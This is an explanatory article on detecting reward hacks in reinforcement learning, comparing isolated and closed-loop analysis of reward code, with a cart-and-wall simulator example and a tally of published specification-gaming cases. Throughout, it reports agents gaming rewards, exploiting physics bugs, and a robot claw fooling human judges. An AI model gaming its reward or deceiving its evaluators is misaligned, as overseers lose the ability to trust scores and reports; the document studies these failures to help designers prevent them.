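# Analysing reward code alone or over the states its environment can reach

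## What does it mean to analyse a reward function without its environment?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a second program gives the outcome a score, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that high scores become more frequent. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Often the robot and the sink exist only inside a simulator, and a few lines of code, called the reward code, compute the reward from the simulator's state.

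Designers can easily get reward functions wrong. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a task in which a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. The agent flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without any stacking. Behaviour that earns high reward in a way the designer did not intend is called a reward hack.

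An analyst can look for such flaws by reasoning about the code in two ways. Isolated analysis examines the reward code alone and considers every input that its types or declared ranges allow. Closed-loop analysis examines the reward code, the environment and the agent together and considers only the situations that the agent can bring about. Isolated analysis is far easier, but it covers many inputs that may never occur.

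### States, actions and rewards

A state is a full description of the simulated world at one moment, and an action is what the agent does in one time step. The transition function takes a state and an action and returns the next state or, if the outcome is random, a probability for each possible next state. A simulator is a program that computes the transition function at each time step.

The environment includes everything that determines the next state and what the agent observes, such as a physics engine, a game, the wrapper code around either, or a software container. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of environment as part of the task specification, alongside the reward, and one of their examples shows why. A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They attribute this failure to the designer's wrong assumptions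 about the simulator's physics.

A policy is the rule by which the agent turns what it observes into an action, nowadays usually a neural network. The reward code is a function R(s, a, s′) of the state s, the action a and the next state s′. Many authors leave out s′, among them Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, but simulators often compute the reward after the step, when the next state is already available. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, with later rewards usually counting for less:

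return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Training aims at a policy with the highest expected return. Because the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, a limit on the reward of a single step also limits the return. If the reward at each step is at most 5 and γ is 0.99, the return of a run is at most 500.

A limit on the reward for any one step does not catch every reward hack. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, another case from Krakovna and colleagues, the agent went in circles and repeatedly hit the same green blocks. The problem was the repetition, which such a limit would not have revealed. The largest possible reward is still a good quantity to start with, because it is a single number and both kinds of analysis can try to compute it.

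### A cart on a track

A 1 kg cart on a straight track can be used to compare analysing reward code alone with analysing it over the states its environment can reach. The cart's state is its position x in metres and its velocity v in metres per second, with forward as positive. The reward code is one line that returns the velocity in the next state, so a cart moving forward at 3 m/s earns 3 at each step.

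The simulator advances in time steps of 0.02 s. At each step it computes the new velocity first and then uses that new velocity to compute the new position:

v′ = v + 0.02 × (u − c·v + w(x))

x′ = x + 0.02 × v′

The action u is the motor's force, and c·v is a drag that grows with speed. The cart's mass is 1 kg, so dividing the force by it changes nothing. The last term, w(x), is the force from a wall behind the starting point that fills the track wherever x is negative. The simulator models the wall as a spring with a stiffness of 100,000 N/m. When x is zero or more, w(x) is zero. When x is negative, w(x) is 100,000 times the cart's depth in the wall in metres, and it pushes the cart forward. The cart starts at rest.

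The designer wants the cart to travel, and the reward suits that purpose. Each step moves the cart 0.02 × v′ metres, so the plain sum of the rewards is the distance gained divided by 0.02.

The designer also intends the motor and the drag to keep the speed at or below 5 m/s, and to that end limits the motor force to 5c in either direction. On the open track, where w(x) is zero, a short argument shows that this works. The velocity update rearranges to

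v′ = (1 − 0.02c) × v + 0.02c × (u/c)

As long as 0.02c is at most 1, the new velocity is a weighted average of the old velocity and u/c. Neither exceeds 5, so their average cannot either, and a cart that starts at rest stays within the limit at every later step. An invariant is a condition that someone claims holds in every reachable state, and the designer's intended invariant for the cart is "v is at most 5".

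### The two maxima

A state is reachable if some sequence of allowed actions leads to it from an allowed starting state in the environment as implemented. Reachability therefore depends on what the running program does, including its finite time steps and rounding, and not on the designer's picture of the physics.

Let I be the set of all inputs (s, a, s′) that the types or declared ranges of the reward code allow. Let K be the set of inputs that can actually arise: s is reachable, a is an allowed action, and s′ is a possible next state. The two quantities to compare are

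M_all = the largest value of R over I

M_reach = the largest value of R over K

M_reach cannot exceed M_all. The reward code can receive the input in K that earns the most, so that input also belongs to I. M_all is therefore at least as large as that input's reward, which is M_reach.

The proof requires K to lie inside I. Types guarantee this, since a function that accepts a 64-bit number never receives anything else. Declared ranges guarantee it only if they are true. If an analyst declares that the cart's velocity lies between −5 and 5 and then computes an M_all of 5, the result depends on an invariant that the analyst has assumed without proof.

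A blood bank model in *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) shows how much bigger I can be than K. The blood bank orders platelets, which expire within days. The state consists of eight numbers: the day of the week, the stock in each of five age classes, the pending order, and a marker for which half of the daily cycle the model is in. The stock in each class and the pending order can each be from 0 to 30, so the declared ranges allow 7 × 31⁶ × 2, or about 12.4 billion, combinations. Most of them make no sense. For example, the ranges permit 30 units in every age class, 150 in all, although the ordering rule forbids any order that would take the total above 30. Gross reports that the full model has 1,684,220 states, roughly one in 7,400 of the combinations. He does not call these the reachable states, but they probably are, because model-checking tools normally build a model outwards from its starting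 state.

In this model, the maximum over all declared inputs (M_all) equals the maximum over reachable states (M_reach). The blood bank agent is penalised 5 for each unit of expected shortage and 1 for each unit it expects to expire. By Gross's formulas, the largest penalty over all the declared ranges is about 40, which occurs when the store is empty on a Wednesday, when mean demand is 8 units. The agent can reach that state by not ordering for a week, so including the impossible 150-unit states does not change the maximum. M_all exceeds M_reach only when the reward code gives its highest values to inputs that never arise.

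### Sound bounds and false alarms

Neither maximum is always computable. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that if a question about what programs compute has the answer yes for some programs and no for others, no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program. For example, a checker that could always determine whether reward code ever returns more than 5 could also determine whether an arbitrary program halts, which no algorithm can do, because one can write reward code that runs that program and then returns 6. Analysers therefore over-approximate by examining a larger but simpler set of behaviours that is certain to contain all the real ones.

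Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a version of the theorem for program analysis and verification in *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*. The theorem concerns programs in general, with no limit on their memory, so individual programs can still be easy to analyse. For example, a reader can see the maximum of the cart's one line of reward code at a glance. The simulator is harder to analyse because it runs in a loop, and M_reach depends on what the loop produces after any number of steps.

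Møller and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Static Program Analysis*, define their subject as reasoning about the behaviour of programs without running them, and they contrast it with testing, which may reveal errors but cannot show that there are none. In the terms used here, a tester who runs the simulator a thousand times and notes the highest reward has a number that is at most M_reach, and possibly well below it. An over-approximating analyser comes from the other side. Its result B is a sound bound if no covered input can exceed it, so that

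M_reach ≤ M_all ≤ B

when the analyser covers all of I. Soundness says nothing about closeness. A bound of a billion on a reward that never passes 5 is perfectly sound.

Using the larger set can cause false alarms, which are warnings about reward values that no reachable state produces. Cousot, in *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, describes the erroneous states as a forbidden zone. A false alarm occurs when the analyser's larger set overlaps this zone but no real execution enters it. A finer approximation often removes the overlap but takes more computation, and Cousot points out that no fully automatic method eliminates false alarms for every program.

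If a sound analyser finds no reward above 5, that is a proof for all the inputs it covers. A warning is weaker evidence, because the environment may never reach the state the analyser flagged. Confirming the fault requires a witness, a concrete sequence of actions that drives the environment into that state.

### One trained policy or every policy

The result of a closed-loop analysis depends on which agent it includes. Much of the existing work starts from an already trained policy. Marzari and colleagues sort this work partly by how much time the analysis covers. Step-wise methods check a single decision of the policy over a set of inputs, without the environment, while multi-step methods follow the policy and environment together along a whole trajectory. This is the same division as between isolated and closed-loop analysis, but applied to a neural network instead of reward code.

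*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020) precisely defines what one fixed policy can reach. Its model of the environment includes a worst-case function, which maps each state and action to a set that must contain every next state with positive probability. Applying the policy and this function once to a set of starting states gives everything reachable in one step, applying them again gives everything reachable in two, and so on.

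If the policy is fixed, the analyst follows one action from each state. To cover every policy that training might find, the analyst has to follow every allowed action from each state, and the resulting set contains all the states that any single policy can reach. M_reach, as defined above, is the maximum over this larger set. A designer who wants to check reward code before training needs the larger set because no trained policy exists yet.

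Gross's tool starts at the initial state, gets the trained policy's order, adds every next state that has a positive probability, and repeats this for each new state. To check whether the blood bank runs out of stock, it needed 5,209 of the full model's 1,684,220 states. The trained policy never places seven of the possible order sizes, so the outcomes of those orders don't affect the result.

The answers, like the counts, differ sharply. Under the trained policy, the probability of an empty store within 200 steps is 2.9%. Under the best policy, which Gross computed from the full model, it is about 3 in 10 billion. Both numbers are correct, but neither can replace the other. Reward bounds also depend on the policy. A bound that Gross's method established for the current policy might fail after further training, which is a serious weakness because training searches for policies that earn more.

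In the cart example, a policy that always applies full forward force never touches the wall, so the open-track argument covers it and its reward never exceeds 5. But training might also try policies that drive the cart backwards, and the argument doesn't cover those that hit the wall.

### Two candidate bounds for the cart

The cart's reward code is quick to analyse in isolation. It receives a velocity as a 64-bit floating-point number and returns it unchanged, so M_all is the largest finite number in that format, about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. This bound holds for any finite reward the cart might earn, and it is exact because one legal input produces it. However, no designer would consider it a realistic speed for the cart.

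The other candidate, 5, is a claim about M_reach. It rests on the weighted-average argument, which held on the open track because w(x) was zero there. If an agent reverses into the wall, w(x) becomes positive and the spring pushes the cart forwards. If the speed still stays at or below 5 m/s, every warning about a higher reward is a false alarm, and the figure from isolated analysis is correct but of no practical use to the designer. If some sequence of actions takes the cart past 5 m/s, 5 is not a sound bound, and only the absurd figure is.

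## How many reward hacks come from the reward and how many from the environment?

People who study reward hacks usually sort them into two kinds. A reward fault is a flaw that lets an agent earn unintended reward while staying within the environment's intended rules. An environment fault is a bug or missing constraint in the environment that an agent uses to earn reward. Dharna and colleagues divide their anecdotes in much the same way, but they warn that the boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment jointly define the task. Counting hacks of each kind therefore requires a test for telling them apart, and there are at least three candidates.

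### Three tests that can disagree

The flaw test classifies a hack by which part of the program departs from what its designer needed, and the repair test by which part people changed to stop the behaviour. The information test classifies it by what an analyst would have had to know to foresee it: the reward code alone, the reward code plus a fact or two about the environment, or the environment in full. Only the information test bears on the choice between isolated and closed-loop analysis, but the published classifications use the other two.

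In CoastRunners, the boat-racing game from the previous section, the player gets extra points for hitting targets along the track. The researchers used the game's score as the reward, as was usual for game-playing agents, and assumed that a high score would mean a finished race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it still scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

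By the flaw test, this is a reward fault. The game's makers intended the targets to reappear, and the score added up correctly. The mistake was to use that score as a stand-in for winning the race. The repair test gives no answer, because Dharna and colleagues describe no repair. The information test suggests an environment fault, because a rule that adds points for each target hit doesn't show that three targets stand within one turning circle, or that they reappear fast enough for circling to earn more points than finishing. Dharna and colleagues think a different layout of targets, or a track with no lagoon, would probably have prevented the circling. They conclude that "one cannot just analyze the reward function alone".

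The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a separate agent controls each unit of an army. Its designers rewarded the agents for damaging enemy units, counting both lost hit points and lost shield points as damage. Units of one race, the Protoss, regain their shields over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to leave these units alive and repeatedly let their shields recover, then shoot the shields down again.

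If k is an enemy's shield before a step and k′ its shield afterwards, the shield part of the reward is, in simplified form,

max(0, k − k′)

Suppose an enemy's shield holds 50 points, so the agents earn 50 for stripping it once. If they let it refill and strip it again, they have earned 100, though the enemy is in the same condition as after the first attack. An analyst who reads only this formula can see that a fall in k is rewarded and a rise is not penalized, so agents can keep earning reward from a shield that recovers for as long as the battle lasts. The analyst then needs only one fact about StarCraft, whether shields recover, and any player could supply it.

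This hack is a reward fault by the flaw test, since regeneration is a normal feature of the game. By the information test it falls between a reward fault and an environment fault, because the reward code and one fact would have been enough to find it. The designers could repair it by changing the reward to ignore shield damage or by switching off regeneration in the environment.

The other StarCraft case comes from early experiments on the same benchmark, in which the agents received no extra reward for partial progress. Jakob Foerster recalls that the rewards were going up and the team thought the agents were learning. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had left the simulator's "field of control". StarCraft II's built-in AI then took over their units and fought rather well.

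Rewarding victory seems reasonable. The flaw was in the code that connects the agents to the game, so this is an environment fault by the flaw test. It is also one by the information test, since an analyst would have needed to know the boundary rule and have some idea of how well the built-in AI fights compared with a half-trained agent.

The repair test also gives this answer, but only because the researchers chose to change the boundary logic so that the built-in AI could no longer step in. Dharna and colleagues remark that if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for the takeover, the case would count as hacking the reward function and would appear in the other half of their discussion. The bug and the agents' behaviour would have been the same, so a hack's class under the repair test can depend on which file someone chose to edit.

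The tests differ in other ways on two more of Dharna and colleagues' anecdotes. In one, a robot claw learned from people who judged on a screen whether it was holding an object. It learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Dharna and colleagues classify this under reward, but the researchers who trained the claw fixed the problem by adding visual depth cues to the picture, without changing the scoring method.

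In the other anecdote, an agent playing Pokémon Red earned reward for screens unlike any it had seen before. It stayed in the starting town, where animated water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new screens. The fix changed one number in the reward, raising the threshold for novelty. But the problem depended on the combination of the novelty reward, the game's random animations and the agent's use of raw pixels as input.

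### Six anecdotes of each kind

Dharna and colleagues present 26 anecdotes from the work of over 100 researchers. In their section on reward hacking, they put six under reward and six under environment. The even split comes from how they arranged their material, and they don't offer it as a measurement. They say the hide-and-seek anecdote could easily have gone under reward. They put it under environment because the researchers had repaired one of its exploits by changing both the reward and the environment. Moving it to reward would make the split seven to five.

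### A tally of 62 cases

Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind maintains a longer collection, *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public spreadsheet to which anyone can submit cases through a form. A copy from April 2024 contains 62 entries, most described in a sentence or two. The entries aren't labelled by cause, so the table below gives a new count, made by applying the flaw test to the descriptions alone. No second coder checked the count, and it excludes entries added after April 2024.

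The coding rule has six steps, and each entry goes into the first class that fits:

1. The agent fooled a human judge, or a reward that a model had learned from data.
2. The agent exploited errors in a learned model that imitates the environment.
3. The agent used a bug in a physics engine or game, or achieved something that the simulated world should plainly forbid, such as passing through a wall.
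4. The agent used something else that the designers had left open, such as an unprotected file, a quirk of the hardware or a gap in the rules.
5. Everything worked as built, and the score paid for the wrong behaviour.
6. The description doesn't settle the matter.

| Class | Entries | Share | Titles in the spreadsheet, some shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human judge or learned reward | 6 | 10% | Goal classifiers; Reward modeling (Hero, Montezuma, Pong, Private Eye); Robot hand |
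| 2. Learned model of the environment | 2 | 3% | Model-based planner; World Models |
| 3. Physics or game-engine bug | 18 | 29% | Aircraft landing; Ceiling; Evolved creatures (clapping, floor collisions, self-intersection, suffocation, twitching); Half Cheetah; Hide-and-seek; Impossible superposition; Montezuma room; Player Disappearance; Qbert million; Sonic; Strategy game; Superweapons; Walking up walls; Wall Sensor |
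| 4. Other environment fault | 13 | 21% | Block moving; Data order; Eurisko (authorship, fleet); Football; Gripper; Indolent Cannibals; Logic gate; Oscillator; Playing dumb; Program repair (files); Tic-tac-toe; Timing attack |
| 5. Reward fault | 21 | 34% | Bicycle; Boat race; CycleGAN; Dying to Teleport; Evolved creatures (falling, pole vaulting); Lego; Line following; Long legs; Minitaur; Overkill; Pancake; Pinball; Program repair (sorting); Qbert cliff; Road Runner; Roomba; Running gaits; Soccer; Tetris; Text generator |
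| 6. Unclear | 2 | 3% | Go pass; Montezuma key |

Classes 3 and 4 together contain 31 environment faults, half the entries, compared with 21 reward faults. If the learned models count as environments, and the human judges and learned rewards count as rewards, the totals are 33 environment faults and 27 reward faults.

Some of these decisions could reasonably go the other way. A program called Eurisko won a war-game tournament by spending its budget on a huge number of stationary, defenceless ships. A simulated footballer kicked the ball out of play so that the goalkeeper had to throw it in, which left a clear shot at goal. In an artificial-life simulation where giving birth took no energy, one species lived largely by eating its young. In all three, the rules worked as written but had a gap, which the table counts as an environment fault. Blaming the objective instead would give 28 environment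 faults and 24 reward faults. Conversely, two entries counted as reward faults, in which bodies grew very tall and then fell over, could be blamed on the environment for not limiting body size. That change alone would give 33 environment faults and 19 reward faults.

Where the entries came from matters at least as much. Fourteen of the 62 come from, or reached the spreadsheet through, a 2018 collection by Joel Lehman and colleagues about the surprising creativity of digital evolution. Eleven of those 14 are environment faults and three are reward faults. Without them, the tally is 20 environment faults to 18 reward faults. So most of environment faults' apparent lead comes from one collection, whose editors were looking for surprises in evolutionary algorithms.

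The tally isn't independent of the twelve anecdotes in Dharna and colleagues either, because at least six of them are also in the spreadsheet: the boat race, the robot claw, the hide-and-seek game, the evolved radio (listed as "Oscillator"), an image-translation system that hid information in its output, and an agent that exploited a learned model of the game Doom. The tally and the paper classify all six the same way, but this is weak support because the tally's coding rule borrows the paper's distinction.

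### What the tally implies for each kind of analysis

Analysing the reward code alone could clearly have found two of the 21 reward faults, though not necessarily all 21, because spotting these two requires no knowledge of a simulator. In one, a program-repair algorithm had to make a sorting program produce sorted output. It made the program return an empty list, which the evaluation accepted as sorted. In the other, programmers accidentally flipped the sign of a text generator's reward, so the model learned to write what they had meant to discourage.

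Most of the others are more like the StarCraft shields. The reward code for the Lego task gives a high value when the red block lies upside down with its bottom face in the air, and an analyst can find that input without a simulator. But the environment determines whether the robot arm can turn the block over and whether this is easier than stacking. An analyst with only the reward code can therefore suspect a hack in such cases but cannot produce the witness that would confirm it.

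In at least six of the 21 reward faults, the agent repeatedly collected rewards of ordinary size, which a limit on the reward for a single step would have missed. Besides the boat race, examples include a bicycle that circled its goal, a soccer robot that vibrated against the ball and a pinball player that nudged the table so that the ball kept crossing the same switch.

The size of the reward is also an unreliable sign of a hack when the fault is in the environment. An evolved program for landing aircraft produced forces so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and treated them as zero, which earned a perfect score. The designer hoped for a perfect score, so comparing the largest reachable reward with the largest intended one would not have revealed the fault. By contrast, a check on the largest reachable reward might well have caught the fault in the Half Cheetah entry, where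 an agent rewarded for forward velocity set a simulated animal spinning until a number overflowed.

### A count of training episodes

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, tried to measure how often reward hacking happens. The first version of their paper, from July 2025, covered 15,247 training episodes, each a complete attempt at a task. They used six categories: specification gaming, reward tampering, proxy optimization, objective misalignment, exploitation patterns and wireheading. Tampering and wireheading usually refer to an agent interfering with the process that produces its reward. None of the six corresponds neatly to environment faults, though exploitation patterns seems closest.

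Experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes and found hacking in 21.3% of them. Specification gaming made up 39.8% of the hacks, proxy optimization 31.2% and objective misalignment 18.7%. If each hack received one category, the other three categories share the remaining 10.3%. The category nearest to environment bugs is one of those three, so it accounts for at most about a tenth of the hacks (2.2% of the labelled episodes), far below the 29% for engine bugs in the spreadsheet tally.

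Collections of anecdotes may well exaggerate how common engine bugs are, but we can't conclude from these numbers that they do so threefold. An agent that slips through a wall to gain points could just as easily count as specification gaming, the largest category. The 10.3% is an upper limit for three labels only, so the true share of environment faults could be higher.

The labels for the other 13,091 episodes came from agreement among the automatic detectors that the study was meant to evaluate. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular. They report the detectors' accuracy only on the expert-labelled episodes. The hacking rate in the full set was 23.7%, and they describe the patterns in that set as exploratory.

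The episodes are also not independent observations, because an agent that has learned a hack will tend to repeat it across episodes. The study used 15 environments and 5 training algorithms, so there were at most 75 pairings, with an average of at least 28 expert-labelled episodes each. The effective sample size is probably much closer to the number of trained agents than to the 2,156 episodes.

In the expert-labelled episodes, hacking was more common in Atari games (28.7%) than in tasks built on the physics simulator MuJoCo (16.2%). This is at most weak evidence that bugs in physics engines are not the main source of hacks, because the two groups also differ in their rewards, their actions and the algorithms that suit them. Shihab and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference in actions, but they did not isolate that cause.

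They also ran a controlled experiment of 600 training runs, varying how dense the reward was, how complex it was and how well it matched the true objective. A well-matched reward lowered hacking by 31.2%, the largest effect of the three. They did not vary the quality of the environment, so the experiment doesn't show how much fixing the simulator instead would have reduced hacking. I would want the underlying data before relying on the exact figure.

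The paper gives 31.2% as the size of this effect, as proxy optimization's share of the hacks, and as the Atari rate in the full set. Its discussion also gives 31.2% as the gap between discrete and continuous tasks, although the Atari and MuJoCo rates in the full set differ by only about 13 percentage points.

The second version, from January 2026, has a new title, a new abstract and a new method, the Evaluator Stress Test. The test checks whether a score changes when something that should not affect it is changed, such as formatting or a quirk of the physics. Shihab and colleagues also added 1,200 examples from language models, and their abstract now mentions only the 2,156 expert-labelled episodes.

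The method's precision, the share of flagged episodes that really are hacks, is 78.4%, and its recall, the share of hacks that it flags, is 81.7%. The first version reported the same two figures but credited them to a set of six separate detectors. It also reported the same 54.6% reduction in hacking from countermeasures. Until there is an explanation for why a new method gives identical results, neither version is a firm basis for a hacking rate.

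### A faulty reward in a world without physics

A reward can also fail when the simulator is not at fault. In a gridworld, for example, an agent moves from square to square on a board, and there is no physics engine that could miscalculate contact forces or let the agent slip through walls.

A designer who judges each square by itself can still go wrong, because training maximises the sum over a whole run. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an agent earns 1 for entering the goal square, which ends the run, and 0.1 for each step it spends on the square next to it. The goal square is rightly worth more than its neighbour. But with a discount factor of 0.99, waiting next to the goal forever earns

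0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.99² + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

which is ten times the reward for finishing. The best policy under this reward never reaches the goal.

Fixing every simulator bug would therefore not end reward hacking. This does not establish how often designers write faulty rewards, or how often agents hack them, since an agent may never discover the behaviour that a faulty reward favours.

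### What a proper sample would need

The counts above are not prevalence rates, because people report striking failures, such as the burning boat that goes in circles, more often than dull ones. If a simulated robot sinks through the floor because of a mistyped contact setting, a programmer fixes the setting and doesn't write a paper about it. Reward faults also go unreported, for example when a designer notices a badly chosen weight after an hour of training and changes it. Nobody knows whether environment faults or reward faults go unreported more often, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

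A better study would begin with a defined population, such as every training run at several laboratories over six months, including abandoned runs. It would log the runs before anyone knew which had gone wrong. Reviewers would have to inspect a random sample of behaviour, not just runs with strange rewards, because an agent that exploits a bug to win a game may earn the same reward as one that wins fairly.

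The study would also need a fixed rule for what counts as one hack. The hide-and-seek entry in the spreadsheet describes four exploits but is counted once in the tally. Two coders should classify each hack independently and report how often they agree. They should record the flaw, the repair and the information needed in separate columns, since a single label would not show where the tests give different results.

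If about half of reward hacks come from environment faults, estimating that share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 385 independent hacks. If one run in five produces a hack, collecting that many takes more than 1,900 runs. The spreadsheet's 62 entries would give a margin of about 12 points either way, even if they were a random sample.

Such a study would still apply the information test only in hindsight, when it is easy to overestimate what one could have foreseen. A fairer test would collect predictions before training. One group of analysts would receive only the reward code, another would receive the reward code and the environment, and both would write down the hacks they expected. The researchers would then train the agents and count how many of the hacks that occurred each group had predicted.

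## How do states thought unreachable become reachable?

The cart's limit of 5 m/s holds on the open track, but an agent can also reverse into the wall, where the simulator produces a physically impossible result.

### Penetration between time steps

Suppose the cart is 0.05 m in front of the wall and moving backwards at 5 m/s, with the motor in full reverse. At that speed the motor force and the drag cancel, so the cart moves 0.1 m in the next step of 0.02 s. The simulator computes the wall's force from the position at the start of the step, when the cart was still outside, so nothing slows it down. One step later the cart is 0.05 m inside the wall. The spring now pushes it forwards with 100,000 × 0.05 = 5,000 N, and the simulator applies that force for the whole step:

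v′ = −5 + 0.02 × 5,000 = 95

x′ = −0.05 + 0.02 × 95 = 1.85

The cart leaves the wall at 95 m/s, and the reward is 95. Its kinetic energy, ½ × 1 kg × v², has risen from 12.5 J to 4,512.5 J.

A real spring of this stiffness would absorb all 12.5 J and stop the cart at a depth of about 1.6 cm. At 5 cm the spring stores 125 J that nothing supplied. The simulator then adds the other 4,375 J by holding the force at 5,000 N for 0.02 s, although a real bounce would be over in about 0.01 s and the force would fall as the cart moved out.

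So 5 is not a sound bound, and a warning about higher rewards would have been correct. The maximum is also higher than 95. A cart that enters at 5 m/s and is d metres deep when the spring first acts gets a speed of −5 + 2,000d. If it is right at the wall's edge before its last step outside, it goes in 0.1 m and leaves at 195 m/s. Even a cart that reverses at 1 m/s can leave at up to 39 m/s.

The detour can also be worthwhile over a whole run. If c is 1, a cart that leaves the wall at 95 m/s and then drives forward gets 90 m further than it would have at a steady 5 m/s, a distance that takes 18 seconds to drive at top speed.

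With a time step of 0.001 s, the cart is at most 5 mm deep when the spring first acts. It spends about ten steps inside the wall, and if we leave out the motor and the drag, it comes out at between 4.98 and 5.02 m/s, depending on where it stood when it crossed the edge. The designer's invariant is still false, but by less than half a percent. (This sensitivity to the time step is what makes shortening it a useful diagnosis.)

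The cart's simulator has a fixed time step, but some simulators calculate theirs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes soft robots that Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved in 2013. To save computing time, the simulator estimated how long a time step it could use from the number of cells in a robot's body, with longer steps for robots with fewer cells.

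Over the generations, the robots' bodies shrank to a few cells, which gave them long time steps. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, before the simulator could detect a collision. The simulator corrected this with an upward force, which gave the robots free energy, and they vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground. The researchers added damping at ground contact, raised the minimum body size and changed the rule for the time step.

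The cart's agent has to time its approach to a fixed step, but evolution could lengthen the step by changing the robot's body. An analyst who assumed the step of a typical body would have missed the problem.

### Integration error and overflow

A simulator can also create energy when nothing collides. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks, and some evolved to swim by twitching small body parts very fast. According to Lehman and colleagues, the simulator first used a simple Euler method, which treats each rate of change as constant during each time step. This worked for ordinary motion, but errors accumulated when parts moved quickly and propelled the creatures at unrealistic speeds.

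A weight on a frictionless spring shows why speed matters. If the simulator updates both position and velocity from their old values, each step of length h multiplies the energy by

1 + ω²h²

where ω measures how fast the weight oscillates, in radians per second. With h at 0.02 s and ω at 1, the energy grows by 0.04% per step, or about 2% in a second. With ω at 10 it grows by 4% per step and is seven times as large after one second. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a weight on a spring, but the same kind of error would favour fast twitching over slow strokes.

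His creatures also found a bug in the collision code that threw a creature into the air when two corners of its own body touched in a certain way.

Errors of this kind make a quantity too large, but overflow can also make it too small. In the aircraft-landing program that scored perfectly because huge forces counted as zero, the task was to set the pressure on two drums that brake the cable an aircraft catches with its hook. Robert Feldt, who ran the experiment in 1997, expected evolution to need many generations. It produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers, and he began to suspect the simulator only after finding no bug in the evolutionary algorithm. In real physics, an aircraft can't stop quickly without a large force, but the simulator could record a quick stop with zero force because the recorded force no longer depended on how hard the aircraft braked.

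HalfCheetah, the simulated animal that spun until a number overflowed, was meant to run. In *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) automatically tuned the settings of an existing algorithm and found that the animal had learned to cartwheel. A stumble could turn into a flip, and successive flips built up far more speed than running. Eventually MuJoCo, the physics engine, logged a warning that the simulation was unstable and an acceleration was infinite, undefined or huge.

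Two separate expectations failed here. Cartwheeling is unusual but not obviously unphysical, and it alone would have broken a speed limit estimated from running. The numerical failure came later, at speeds the engine couldn't handle. An undefined number can also pass a simple guard, because in standard floating-point arithmetic any test of the form "is this greater than 100?" is false for it.

### Contact and actuation rules

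Some states that look impossible arise without any numerical error, from the way the physics engine handles motors and contact between bodies. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo among movable boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders built shelters and locked the ramps in place so that the seekers couldn't climb in. The seekers then brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter.

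Dharna and colleagues quote a blog post in which Baker and colleagues explain why this "box surfing" works. The agents move by applying a force to themselves, and the simulator lets them do so whether or not they are standing on the ground. A seeker on top of a box could therefore push itself along and take the box with it, whereas a person on a crate would have only the crate to push against. The rule probably looked harmless when the agents were expected to stay on the floor.

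The hiders got rid of the ramps. When they pushed a ramp into a corner of the play area at the right angle, it went through the wall, where the seekers couldn't use it. Baker and colleagues attribute this to MuJoCo's contact physics. MuJoCo treats contacts as soft, so it allows bodies to overlap slightly and computes a force that pushes them apart. A harder push produces a deeper overlap. Likewise, a motor that presses the cart against its wall with a steady 5 N holds the cart 0.05 mm inside the wall.

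Soft-contact physics engines normally let objects overlap slightly, even though the designer of a walled arena thinks of an object inside a wall as impossible. Many engines push overlapping bodies apart by the shortest route, so an object that gets past the middle of a thin wall comes out on the far side. This may be what happened to the ramps.

Game engines have similar gaps. In the video game NERO, players put up walls to teach their evolving robots to go around obstacles. The robots evolved a wiggle that let them climb the walls, because of what Lehman and colleagues call a little-known bug in the Torque game engine.

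### Guards removed or never written

Sometimes the physics engine would allow a state, and only the surrounding code keeps agents out of it. Simulated walking tasks commonly end a run when the robot's torso drops below a set height, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. While the rule is in force, "the torso is above this height" is an invariant for every state from which the run continues, but we can't infer from it what the physics engine allows below that height.

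Batra and colleagues removed the rule from a humanoid walking task. They wanted to find as many different gaits as possible and sorted them by the proportion of time each foot spent on the ground. A value of zero seemed unreachable to them, since a walker has to put its feet down. But they told Dharna and colleagues that the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to propel itself with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air, which brought the contact time for each foot close to zero. A six-legged robot in earlier work by Cully and colleagues had done something similar by flipping onto its back.

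I would not call this a simulator bug, because a body can slide along on its hips. The researchers mistakenly assumed the body would walk, but the program simulated any way that body could move.

In other cases, nobody had written the guard. The first version of the hide-and-seek arena had no outer boundary, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. In another case from Lehman and colleagues, William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' energy model scored as excellent. The physicists patched the model, but the next search found results that broke a different physical law, and they then ended the collaboration.

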